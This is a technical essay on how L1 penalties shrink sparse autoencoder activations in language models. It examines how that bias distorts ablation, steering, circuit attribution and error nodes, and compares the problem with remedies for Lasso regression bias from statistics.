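Refinement removed almost two-thirds of the TopK SAE's error, even though that SAE had no penalty on its activation magnitudes. A large reduction in error is therefore not evidence of shrinkage. Refinement never increases the squared error, and it reduces the error of any SAE whose activations weren't already optimal for its support.

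When latents overlap, a one-pass encoder can only approximate their best strengths, even with perfect training. For example, suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two features are present at once. Every point in the plane lies between two of the directions, so an iterative solver can work out which features are present and how strong they are.

An encoder has to compute the first feature's strength with a single row of weights, w. When the first and second features are present together, the result must not depend on the second feature's strength, so w must be perpendicular to the second direction. By the same argument, w must be perpendicular to the third. But the second and third directions span the plane, so w must be zero, and a zero row can't detect the first feature. Choosing the active latents with TopK doesn't help, because each chosen latent's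 strength still comes from one fixed row of weights.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this result. They consider inputs that combine up to K features (K ≥ 2) and are compressed into fewer dimensions than there are features. Even when the compressed vector contains enough information to recover the features exactly, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity can't do so for every combination. They call the difference between the encoder's output and the optimal feature strengths the amortisation gap. The theorem doesn't give the size of this gap in a language model.

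Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the encoders of trained SAEs by replacing them with gradient pursuit, an iterative method that adds latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths. Unlike support-frozen refinement, gradient pursuit chooses the latents as well as their strengths. The encoders of L1 SAEs fell well short of gradient pursuit, and correcting their scale and offset closed only part of the gap.

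They also found that decoders from L1 SAEs with an L0 of about 100 often worked better with gradient pursuit than decoders from much sparser SAEs, even when gradient pursuit was limited to 10 latents. This may mean that a strong penalty damages the decoder directions, which neither γ nor refinement would detect. They caution that L0 is a noisy measure here because L1 SAEs tend to have many latents with very low activations.

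The direction of the change distinguishes shrinkage from the encoder's other errors. If refinement moves one activation from 10 to 11 and another from 5 to 4, the reconstruction may improve a great deal while the average activation stays the same. A penalty on the activations mostly lowers them, so removing it should raise the average. In Bal's experiment, refinement raised the average by 22.5% in the SAE trained with the penalty and barely changed it in the TopK SAE, which was trained without the penalty. The TopK SAE serves as a control because interference and regression dilution can also lower an encoder's activations. In this experiment, they evidently had little net effect.

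The 22.5% figure is still hard to generalize because it comes from one toy study by a single independent researcher, who reports no error bars for this test and describes the absolute numbers as calibration for an easy case. The researcher also doesn't say how the change was averaged, which matters when weak latents lose a larger share of their activation. If two activations rise from 9 and 1 to 10 and 2, their total rises by 20%, but the average of the two percentage increases is 56%.

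The refined strengths may also differ from the true strengths. On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 represented features were present on an input, but each SAE used about four latents, so several latents must often have shared one feature or represented none. The toy data include every feature's true strength, which would allow a direct comparison, but the refinement test doesn't include one.

The reductions in error depend even more on the small scale of the experiment. Four latents in an 8-dimensional space can remove about half of an error in a random direction if their strengths can be positive or negative. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 32 latents would remove about 4%. This may be why the toy result differs from Gao and colleagues' result, in which ReLU SAEs remained worse than TopK after refinement. Applying Bal's percentages to the average errors reported elsewhere in the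 same paper would leave the L1 SAE with about a third of the TopK SAE's error.

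## Effects on steering, ablation and circuit attribution

Many methods multiply a latent's decoder direction by its activation, so the error that shrinkage causes in the activation also affects their results. Shrinkage makes no difference when researchers use only the decoder direction.

In the earlier example, an L1 SAE with λ = 2 represents perpendicular features of strength 10 and 2 with activations of 9 and 1. The error term contains the missing unit of each feature. The effect on each method can be calculated with simple arithmetic for this input, but the experimental evidence from language models is less direct.

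### Ablation

Researchers ablate a latent by setting its activation to zero, then measure how the model's output changes. They usually keep the error term so that the rest of the input activation stays the same. Ablating latent i then turns x into x − f_i(x)d_i. This removes 9 of the feature's 10 units for the strong latent, leaving 10%, but only 1 of 2 units for the weak latent, leaving 50%.

If the output responds in proportion to each feature, ablation understates the strong feature's effect by 10% and the weak feature's by 50%. But if a later layer responds only to whether the weak feature is stronger than 0.5, ablating its latent changes nothing, and the feature will seem to play no role.

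Running the SAE again on the ablated vector won't reveal the leftover. The strong feature's remaining strength is 1, which equals λ/2, so the soft threshold sets its activation to zero.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends setting latents to zero on the grounds that a latent is active only when it makes part of x differ from its average value. An L1 penalty weakens this argument, because a latent is also inactive when its feature is present at a strength below λ/2. Setting the activation to zero reduces the feature's strength to λ/2 instead of removing the feature.

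Researchers could also drop the error term. Replacing the input with its reconstruction and then ablating the strong latent removes the strong feature completely, but it also halves the weak one. They could instead subtract the input's whole component along the decoder direction. This works for perpendicular features but removes too much when features overlap. If a feature of strength 2 has a cosine of 0.5 with another of strength 10, the input's component along the weaker feature's direction is 7.

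The best evidence that ablation still works with L1 SAEs comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then ablated the latents that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, where chance is 50%, the ablation reduced how often the classifier's output matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0% and raised its accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%.

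Retraining the classifier's final linear layer after the ablation lowered its match with gender further, to 52.0%. Retraining could have amplified a small remnant of the gender features, so the drop suggests that little usable information about gender remained. The drop doesn't show how much of any single feature remained, because the ablation covered many latents at once.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The simplest method adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction:

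h′ = h + αd.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) and *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) both use this form, the second to steer latents linked to repetitive text. Because d has length 1, α = 5 adds 5 units of the feature regardless of the activation the encoder would have given it. The strong feature in the example goes from 10 to 15, as intended.

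Shrinkage can still distort the measurement of side effects, which *Pre-Intervention Prediction* defines as changes in the activations of other latents. If steering raises another feature from 5 to 6, an L1 SAE that shrinks activations by 1 gives 4 and 5, so the measured change is correct. But if steering raises a feature from 0 to 0.8, its latent stays at zero and the measurement misses the side effect.

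*Clamping* sets a latent to a fixed activation, often a multiple of one observed on real text. Suppose a researcher has seen the strong latent reach 9 and clamps it to twice that value on an input where the feature is absent. The feature then has a strength of 18 instead of 20, which is twice its true strength. Doing the same with the weak latent gives 2 instead of 4. If the researcher clamps the latents on the original input and keeps the error term, that term adds back the missing unit of each feature, so the strengths are 19 and 3.

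Researchers often try a range of multiples for each latent and keep the one that produces the best output. Shrinkage is then mostly harmless, because it only changes which multiple they choose. Reaching a strength of 20 takes a multiple of 2.2 instead of 2, and bringing the weak feature to 4 takes a multiple of 4. But a range that stops at 3 would be too narrow for the weak feature.

Sweeping the steering multiple doesn't correct for shrinkage if every latent gets the same multiple. Weak latents still get a smaller push relative to their true strengths, so they seem less effective than they are. For example, if shrinkage reduces two activations from 10 and 2 to 9 and 1, clamping both latents at twice their activations gives 18 and 2, and no common multiple can restore the original ratio of five to one. Using the same multiple for an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE also compares them at different steering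 strengths.

The effect of shrinkage on steering also depends on whether steering strength is measured in multiples of a latent's maximum activation or of its standard deviation. Suppose a latent is active on every input, with true strengths between 6 and 10, and an L1 SAE lowers each activation by 1. The maximum is then too low, but the standard deviation is correct. If the latent is off on most inputs, both are too low.

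*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) illustrates how much steering strength can matter. Steering by a quarter of a standard deviation changed the probability of the model's answer by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%. Steering by five times the maximum activation changed the first token of the answer in 15% to 68% of cases, depending on the setting. Across such a wide range, a 10% error in strength probably matters little, but a 50% error could matter near the point where the output changes.

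### Steering with L1 autoencoders in 2026

Some recent work still uses L1 SAEs. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) trained an L1 SAE with unit-length decoder directions for each attention head they steered. Each SAE reconstructs its head's queries, the vectors that determine which tokens the head takes information from.

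For each behaviour, such as planning a short path or a safe path through a grid, they average the latent activations over examples to get a prototype. They then adjust the activations on a new input in small steps. Each step raises the probability of the target behaviour, which the method calculates from the squared distances between the current activations and the prototypes. Working out the gradient gives a step of

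2η(c_target − Σ_k P_k c_k),

where c_k is the prototype of behaviour k, P_k is its current probability and η is the step size.

The steering step depends on differences between prototypes, so a constant shortfall in activation cancels for any latent that is active in all the examples. It doesn't cancel for latents that are active only for the target behaviour. If two such latents have true strengths of 10 and 2 and the shortfall is 1, the step moves them in a ratio of nine to one instead of five to one. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas sweep η, which changes the size of the step but not this ratio.

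When an intervention decodes the SAE activations and puts the result into the model without the error term, it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For example, if shrinkage makes a reconstructed query 10% too short in a model that doesn't normalize queries, each of its attention scores before the softmax shrinks by 10%, and the head spreads its attention more evenly.

The method reportedly matched or outperformed prompting and several other steering methods at path planning, controlling the style of educational feedback and making answers more truthful. L1 SAEs can therefore be useful for steering, but the comparison doesn't show whether the same SAEs would work better with corrected activations.

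### Swapping features

Some edits remove one feature and add another, and shrinkage affects both steps. Suppose an input contains the name Mary with a strength of 10, and a researcher wants to replace it with John. If shrinkage reduces both features' activations from 10 to 9, subtracting Mary's activation leaves 1 unit of Mary, and adding John's gives 9 units of John. The difference between them is 8 units, instead of the 10 that a perfect swap would produce.

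For a feature of strength g with a shortfall of δ, the new name's lead over the old one after the swap is g − 2δ. If both names have strength 2 and δ is 1, the edit produces a tie. A swap therefore fails completely once shrinkage reaches half the feature's strength.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested edits to sparse autoencoder latents on GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They subtracted latents active on the original sentence and added latents active on a target sentence, using the observed activations and leaving the error term in place. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the target sentence's real activations.

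When each edit changed at most two latents, L1 SAEs did markedly worse than directions computed from labelled examples, while Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with those directions. This is consistent with shrinkage making edits fail, but the SAEs also differed in other ways. For example, the TopK SAEs had three active latents per input, the same as the number of sentence properties the researchers wanted to edit.

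Another of their tests gives some reason to doubt that shrinkage was the main cause. They replaced the model's activations with the average activation plus the SAE's error term. If the error term had contained half of each name, the model should have kept much of its ability to do the task. With L1 SAEs trained on sentences from the task, the model lost nearly as much of that ability as it did with the average activation alone. The error term therefore contained little of the information needed for the task, so severe shrinkage of the relevant features seems unlikely.

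I don't think Makelov and colleagues' results settle why the L1 SAEs did worse. An alternative explanation is that these SAEs had split each name across several latents, but they found that changing more latents per edit helped only marginally.

### Attribution scores

Ablating thousands of latents one at a time takes too long, so researchers estimate the effects with gradients. Marks and colleagues use these estimates to find *sparse feature circuits*, networks of latents that account for a particular behaviour. They choose a measure m of the model's output, such as the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". For each latent, they then estimate how much m would change if the latent's activation changed from its actual value a to another value a′:

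score = (∂m/∂a)(a′ − a).

For a single input, a′ is zero, so the score is the activation times the gradient, apart from its sign. To improve the estimate, the gradient is averaged over ten points between a′ and the activation, a method called integrated gradients.

They compute the gradient with the error term included, so the model receives its original input activation and the gradient is correct. Shrinkage enters through the activation. Suppose that m rises by 1 for every unit of either feature in the example:

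| Node | True contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong latent | 10 | 9 |
| Weak latent | 2 | 1 |
| Error term | 0 | 2 |

The scores of the two latents have a ratio of nine to one instead of the true five to one. The total is still 12, but the error term now scores higher than the weak latent.

A circuit includes only nodes whose scores exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the weak latent is excluded even though its feature contributes 2. A lower threshold would include it, but shrinkage can also change the order in which latents enter the circuit. If m rose by 6 for every unit of the weak feature, that feature would contribute 12, more than the strong feature's 10. The scores would be 6 and 9, so the strong latent would enter first even though its feature contributes less.

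Shrinkage can't reverse the sign of a latent's attribution score, because activations stay at or above zero, but it could reduce the score to zero by switching the latent off.

Researchers find many circuits by comparing pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". If a latent's feature has strengths of 10 and 6 on the two inputs and λ = 2, the activations are 9 and 5. Their difference of 4 is correct because both activations shrink by λ/2. But if the feature is absent from one input, only the other activation shrinks, so the difference is too small by λ/2. This probably applies to many latents that detect singular or plural nouns, because each should be active on only one of the two inputs.

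Marks and colleagues checked their estimates against the exact effects of changing the activations and found that the two agreed well, except when the estimates used simple gradients in some early parts of the model. This check can't detect shrinkage, because the exact calculation also changes the strong latent by 9 units. Both methods therefore give 9 when the feature contributes 10.

### Error nodes

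The error term has its own node in these circuits because the latents alone don't add up to the model's actual activations. In the example, shrinkage alone gives the error node a score of 2 out of a total of 12, or 17%.

In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, error terms accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from qualitatively better SAEs. Neither observation distinguishes error caused by shrinkage from error caused by missing features or badly chosen latents.

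Their training objective allows a rough calculation of how much of the error shrinkage could cause. It uses the length of the error term, not its square:

‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁, with λ = 0.1.

When latents have perpendicular decoder directions, the activations that minimize this objective are too low by λ times the length of the error term. The shortfall is therefore the same for every latent active on an input, but it varies between inputs and would vanish if the SAE reconstructed the input perfectly. With k active latents, shrinkage accounts for a fraction kλ² of the squared error, which is half for 50 latents at λ = 0.1.

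Their SAEs for the residual stream averaged between 54 and 108 active latents, so shrinkage could in principle cause much of the error, but overlap between latents' directions can change this a lot. For example, if every pair of the 50 directions had a cosine of 0.05, the fraction would fall from 50% to about 14%. Real encoders also don't find the best activations, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

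Keeping the error node can make a circuit look more complete than it is. Suppose a circuit contains the strong latent and the error node but not the weak latent. The error node still carries 1 unit of the weak feature, so half of that feature reaches the rest of the model even though its latent isn't in the circuit.

Marks and colleagues measure a circuit's *faithfulness* by setting all nodes outside it to their average values and calculating how much of the model's task performance remains. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on subject-verb agreement. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

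They also did the reverse, ablating nodes from the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error terms in place. Any part of the ablated features left in the error terms wasn't enough for the model to do the task.

Error nodes also matter in SAEs trained without an L1 penalty, so an important error node is not evidence of shrinkage. Marks and colleagues added the JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope to the 2025 conference version of the paper, and removing the residual-stream error nodes again did severe damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on preliminary work with the same SAEs, found that restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers completely repaired this damage. One hypothesis in the report is that the error terms contain features that the model builds up over several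 layers.

The report's average faithfulness scores also call for caution. Some inputs had extreme scores because the model barely preferred the right answer to begin with. When the researchers kept only the inputs on which the model was confident, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Outliers that change the average this much could easily hide an effect of shrinkage.

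### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace SAEs with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder also has sparse latents, but it predicts the output of a model's MLP layers from their input instead of reconstructing a vector. The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, in which the edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A = a_s w,

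where a_s is the activation of s and w measures how strongly one unit of s affects the input to t. Only a_s depends on the encoder's estimate of strength. If it is 10% too low, every edge leaving s is 10% too weak.

Error nodes make up the difference, as they do in sparse feature circuits. But error nodes in these graphs have no incoming edges, so a computation can't be traced back past them. Suppose each latent on a path is driven by one earlier latent, and each has lost half of its strength. Only half of each latent's input can then be traced to the earlier latent, so after three steps about an eighth of the effect is still traceable. If each latent had lost only 10%, 73% of the effect would still be traceable after three steps.

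Shrinkage would also make weak latents more likely to be pruned from a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning cut the number of nodes by about a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

These calculations apply to a transcoder trained with an L1 penalty. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU and a penalty that flattens out for large activations, which should shrink strong latents much less. They also tested their graphs by perturbing latents in the original model, and the results generally agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

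### What normalization cancels

Replacing the input activation with the SAE's reconstruction passes all the shrinkage to the rest of the model at once. Language models undo part of it because each layer normalizes the vector it reads from the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. If every entry is 10% too small, the division cancels the error exactly.

However, an L1 penalty shrinks weak activations by a larger percentage than strong ones. Dividing the true strengths of 10 and 2 by the length of their vector gives 0.98 and 0.20, while dividing the activations of 9 and 1 by the length of theirs gives 0.99 and 0.11. The strong feature is now about 1% too high and the weak one 44% too low, the same errors that remained after dividing by γ.

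Normalization cancels even less of the shrinkage when something else dominates the vector's length. Suppose the SAE's offset has length 20 and is perpendicular to both features. The SAE reproduces it in full, so the total length barely changes when the features shrink. After normalization, the strong feature is 8% too low and the weak one 49% too low. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan found would have the same effect.

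Later layers have a different problem. If every part of the reconstruction is 10% too small, normalization still gives the next layer the correct input. That layer's output therefore has its usual size, but the model adds it to a residual stream that is too small. For example, if the layer adds a feature of strength 5 to a stream containing a feature that should have strength 10, the existing feature has strength 9. The new feature is then 11% too strong relative to the existing one, and the layers after that receive the two features in the wrong proportion.

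Normalization corrects little of the shrinkage from SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, because most models add these outputs to the residual stream before normalizing. If the stream already has a length of 50 and the two features come from an MLP layer, they are still 9.6% and 50% too low after the next normalization, which is almost the full shrinkage. The Pythia-2.8B SAEs trained by Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a lower γ on attention outputs than on the residual stream, so shrinkage also seems to have been greater where normalization corrects less of it.

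Because the model normalizes its activations, an SAE on the residual stream could make every reconstruction 10% too short and still score well on loss recovered. The score would fall much more if an SAE lost the same squared length by halving weak features that affect the model's predictions.

Normalization also reduces the effect of errors in large steering additions. Suppose a researcher clamps the strong latent on an input of length 10 that doesn't contain its feature, which adds the feature at a strength of 18 instead of 20. After normalization, the feature's strength is 0.87 instead of 0.89, a difference of only 2%. The added feature makes up most of the vector's length in both cases, so a small change in its strength has little effect after normalization.

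Attribution scores depend on how the method treats normalization. If m depends on x only through its normalized version, rescaling x doesn't change m, so the gradient is perpendicular to x. An error term equal to a tenth of x then gets a score of zero. Ameisen and colleagues instead hold the normalization divisors fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes the direct effects between latents linear. The same error term would then get a tenth of x's total effect. An error node's score can therefore differ between two methods even when the SAE and the input are the same.

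### Experiments that change more than shrinkage

A literature search found no experiment that varies shrinkage alone and measures its effect on steering or circuits. The comparison by Makelov and colleagues comes closest, but it uses separately trained SAEs, which can differ in their decoder directions and in which latents are active, as well as in how strongly those latents activate. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares steering across SAE architectures, sparsity levels and language models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shrinkage either.

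Training changes unrelated to an L1 penalty can greatly affect steering. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) added a squared-weight penalty to SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active. This roughly doubled the rate of successful steering. About 90% of the latents collapsed, and the paper attributes the improvement to removing weak or redundant directions that would have interfered with steering. A difference in steering between an L1 SAE and another type could have a similar cause.

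Bal warns that shrinkage matters for ranking latents by activation, detecting anomalies with a threshold and comparing activation strengths across inputs. The toy study doesn't test these uses, and its ablation and steering experiments use only TopK SAEs. Its main measure of ablation also would not detect uniform shrinkage. The measure is the change in the target feature divided by the average change in the others, and if the output responds linearly, halving a latent's activation halves both changes and leaves the ratio the same.

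Those experiments did find a much larger failure in the better of two TopK SAEs, where 2 of the 22 recovered features had a latent that pointed almost exactly along the feature's direction but never activated when the feature was present. Ablating such a latent did nothing, although steering with it worked. This happened because two features pointed in opposite directions and shared one latent, which could activate for only one of them.

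Rescaling an L1 SAE's activations after training and measuring the model's predictions tests whole reconstructions, not individual latents. For a more direct test, researchers could apply support-frozen refinement to one L1 SAE's activations, then run the same ablations, clamps and circuit searches with the original and refined activations. Adding a fixed multiple of a decoder direction would provide a control, because refinement shouldn't change its effect on the model's output.

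## The same bias in Lasso regression and its statistical remedies

Statisticians knew about this bias in the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Some of the formulas above come from the Lasso. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed the method to set some coefficients to exactly zero while keeping the fit stable. Others have since found several ways to reduce the bias, and most fixes for SAEs resemble one of them.

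### From regression to autoencoders

Linear regression predicts a response from a weighted sum of predictors. The Lasso chooses the weights, or coefficients, that minimize

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where y contains the observed responses, each column of X is a predictor, and β contains the coefficients. (Tibshirani capped the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of penalizing it, which is equivalent.)

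In one example, Tibshirani predicted the level of prostate-specific antigen in men with prostate cancer from eight measurements. The Lasso kept three of them: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection, which chooses the best-fitting set of predictors and fits them without a penalty, kept the same three. Its coefficients tended to be larger than those from a regression on all eight measurements, while the Lasso's were smaller.

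Each input to an SAE poses the same regression problem. The input activation, minus the offset, is the response, and each of its entries is one observation. The decoder directions are the predictors. The latents' activations are the coefficients, though unlike Lasso coefficients they can't be negative. For the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, each input is a regression with 512 observations and 4,096 predictors. Tibshirani puts all the predictors on the same scale before fitting, because the penalty on a predictor would otherwise depend on its units. SAEs keep decoder directions at unit length for the same reason.

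An SAE differs from Lasso regression in two ways. It has to learn its predictors (the decoder directions), and its encoder predicts the coefficients in one pass instead of solving each regression exactly. The results below therefore describe the optimum of the training objective, which a trained encoder may not reach.

Chaudhry and colleagues also point out that in classical sparse recovery, the number of true predictors is an unknown fact about the data, whereas researchers usually choose an SAE's sparsity themselves to balance interpretability against reconstruction. This makes it less clear what the correct support would be for an SAE.

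### Why the slope of the penalty matters

The shortfall of λ/2 is a special case of a more general rule. Take one latent with true strength g and activation a, and replace the L1 penalty with λp(a), where p can be any increasing function. The loss is

(g − a)² + λp(a).

At a minimum above zero, the slope of the loss is zero, so

g − a = λp′(a)/2,

where p′(a) is the slope of p at a. The bias depends on how fast the penalty is rising at the latent's activation and not on how large the penalty is. A penalty can charge a lot for an active latent without biasing it, provided that the charge has stopped rising.

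For L1, p′ is 1 everywhere, so the bias is always λ/2. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, so p′(a) = 2a, which gives an activation of g/(1 + λ). Tibshirani notes that when the predictors are perpendicular, ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, while the Lasso subtracts the same amount from each. For L0, p is 0 at zero and 1 everywhere else, so its slope is zero for any active latent. The hard threshold therefore leaves every strength above its cut-off, √λ, unchanged.

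Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and Its Oracle Properties*, say a penalty should leave large coefficients nearly unbiased, set small ones to zero, and make the estimates change continuously with the data. A penalty meets the first requirement if its derivative p′ is zero for large coefficients. L1 fails this condition. L0 meets it, but its estimates don't change continuously. With λ = 2, a strength of 1.41 gives an activation of 0, and a strength of 1.42 gives an activation of 1.42.

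Changing the penalty's power doesn't solve the problem. If p(a) = a^q with q above 1, the slope vanishes at zero and small coefficients stay nonzero. If q is below 1, the slope is infinite at zero and the estimate jumps discontinuously, as with L0. Fan and Li note that L1 is the only member of this family that gives estimates that are both sparse and continuous, but it also shifts them by a constant.

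### Refitting the selected predictors

The simplest remedy uses the Lasso only to choose the predictors, then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Statisticians call this post-Lasso least squares, and support-frozen refinement is the same procedure with nonnegative coefficients. For perpendicular predictors, post-Lasso least squares amounts to a hard threshold at λ/2.

The *relaxed Lasso* can also go only part of the way. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simple version that averages the two sets of coefficients:

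β_relaxed = φβ_Lasso + (1 − φ)β_refitted.

The relaxed Lasso refits the selected features with the L1 penalty multiplied by a factor φ between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary Lasso, and φ = 0 gives the full refit, which has no penalty. With λ = 2 and φ = 0.5, perpendicular features of strength 10 and 2 get activations of 9.5 and 1.5. When the features overlap, φ multiplies the whole shortfall, which becomes φ(λ/2)G⁻¹**1**, where G is the matrix of inner products between the selected features.

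The second setting is useful because a λ large enough to keep out false predictors also shrinks the coefficients of the real ones. In the simulations of Hastie and colleagues, the Lasso kept many more predictors than the other methods when tuned for prediction, because its sparser solutions shrank the coefficients too much. The relaxed Lasso could use a large λ and then undo the shrinkage.

Zhang (2010) points out in *Nearly Unbiased Variable Selection Under Minimax Concave Penalty* that refitting can't bring back a predictor the Lasso has dropped, and that the bias itself leads the Lasso to choose the wrong predictors. The three overlapping latents from earlier show how. Suppose that two perpendicular features each have strength 10, and that a third latent has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them but its own feature is absent. With λ = 2, the L1 solution gives the two present features 8.57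 each and the absent one 0.71.

The third latent picks up part of what shrinkage leaves in the error term. Reducing λ makes this false activation smaller but never removes it. Refitting sets it to zero in this example, but only because the input contains no noise. With noise, the third latent would often stay active after refitting.

### Penalizing large coefficients less

The *adaptive Lasso* gives each coefficient its own penalty. It takes a first estimate of every coefficient, for example by least squares, and then runs a Lasso in which each coefficient's penalty is divided by a power of its first estimate. Large coefficients therefore get a small penalty. If the power is 1, the predictors are perpendicular and there is no noise, the first estimate is g and the final one is

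a = max(g − λ/(2g), 0).

With λ = 2, a strength of 10 shrinks by 0.1 and a strength of 2 shrinks by 0.5. Leo Breiman's nonnegative garotte, which inspired the Lasso, has the same formula. It multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor and limits the sum of the factors.

Zou (2006) proposed the adaptive Lasso in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* because the Lasso's bias in large coefficients can make its estimates less accurate. Zou proved that the adaptive Lasso has the *oracle property*, meaning that as the number of observations grows, it performs as well as if the true set of predictors were known in advance. An SAE has no such guarantee, because the entries of an input activation correspond to the observations, and their number is fixed.

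Other remedies build the leniency into the penalty itself. Fan and Li's *smoothly clipped absolute deviation* penalty (SCAD) starts out like L1 and then flattens. Write t for λ/2 and κ for a constant above 2. The bias at activation a is

- t, if a is at most t
- (κt − a)/(κ − 1), if a is between t and κt
- zero, if a is at least κt.

Solving g − a for each case gives the activation:

- max(g − t, 0), if g is at most 2t
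- ((κ − 1)g − κt)/(κ − 2), if g is between 2t and κt
- g, if g is above κt.

Fan and Li recommend κ = 3.7, which roughly minimized the expected error in their calculations, though other values did nearly as well.

Zhang's *minimax concave penalty* (MCP) starts to flatten immediately. Its bias is t − a/κ up to a = κt and zero beyond that. For κ above 1, the activation is zero if g is below t, (g − t)κ/(κ − 1) if g is between t and κt, and equal to g if g is above κt. The penalty approaches L1 as κ grows and L0 as κ falls towards zero.

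The table compares the rules for perpendicular latents, with λ = 2 and κ = 3.7:

| True strength | L1 | L1, refitted | L0 | Adaptive | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.59 | 2.74 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SCAD and MCP remove the bias for strong features but leave much of it for weak ones, which lose the largest share of their strength under L1. Any continuous rule that sets small strengths to zero has this problem, because the activation has to rise from zero to the full strength over some range and is too low throughout that range.

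Zhang tested how often each penalty found exactly the right predictors, using 300 simulated observations of 200 predictors and 100 repetitions. The coefficients that weren't zero were all the same size:

| True predictors | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 71% | 77% |
| 20 | 9% | 62% | 87% |
| 40 | 0% | 27% | 81% |

All three methods used the same λ, set from the estimated noise level and the number of predictors. Choosing the best λ for each method sharply raised the Lasso's score with 10 true predictors, to 88%, but with 40 its score was still only 1%. When more predictors are active, shrinkage leaves more error that false predictors can help fit.

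A flattening penalty can give the loss several local minima, so the answer may depend on where the search starts. With MCP, the loss for two latents with cosine ρ is guaranteed to have a single minimum if κ is above 1/(1 − ρ). Meeting this condition for latents that overlap more requires a larger κ, which leaves a wider range of activations biased. For a cosine of 0.95, κ has to be above 20, so activations as large as 20 times λ/2 are still biased.

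### The case for shrinkage

Tibshirani's argument for the Lasso is that shrinkage can make predictions more accurate overall, because it adds a little bias but can reduce variance by more than enough to compensate. Variance here means how much the predictions would change if the noise in the data were different.

Suppose that the latents are perpendicular, each reading contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. If a feature is absent, a hard threshold gives an average squared error of 0.40, because any noise that passes the threshold keeps its full size. A soft threshold reduces the error to 0.08. For a feature of strength 10, the hard threshold's error is 1 and the soft threshold's is 2, because the soft threshold's shift of 1 adds its square to the error. If all the features present are strong, the soft threshold has the lower total error whenever fewer than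 about a quarter of the candidate features are present. A higher hard threshold would block more of the noise, though, so using the same threshold for both favors the soft one.

Hastie and colleagues make a similar point using *effective degrees of freedom*, a measure of how closely a method's fitted values follow the noise. For the Lasso, this equals the average number of predictors selected. It can be much higher than the number selected in best subset selection, because the search also favours predictors that happen to match the noise. The Lasso's shrinkage offsets the extra fitting to noise that this search causes.

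They compared the methods in simulations of four sizes: 100 observations of 10 predictors, 500 observations of 100, 50 observations of 1,000, and 100 observations of 1,000. Five predictors had large coefficients in the first three sizes and ten in the last, except in one pattern where the coefficients varied in magnitude. The signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true signal divided by that of the noise, ranged from 0.05 to 6. They also varied the correlation between predictors and tuned every method on separate validation data.

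With 10 or 100 predictors, the Lasso predicted better when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and best subset selection predicted better when it was high. For one pattern of coefficients and a moderate correlation, the two methods performed equally well at a ratio of about 1.22 with 10 predictors and 0.42 with 100. With 1,000 predictors, best subset selection often did not predict better than the Lasso even at a ratio of 6. This result may understate how well best subset selection can predict, because the solver had only three minutes for each subset size and rarely proved that it had found the best subset.

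The relaxed Lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly all cases. With 100 predictors, it took about 0.009 seconds to compute a full range of solutions, the same as the Lasso, while best subset selection took two hours. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020), makes the slightly weaker claim that the relaxed Lasso does nearly as well as best subset selection at high signal-to-noise ratios.

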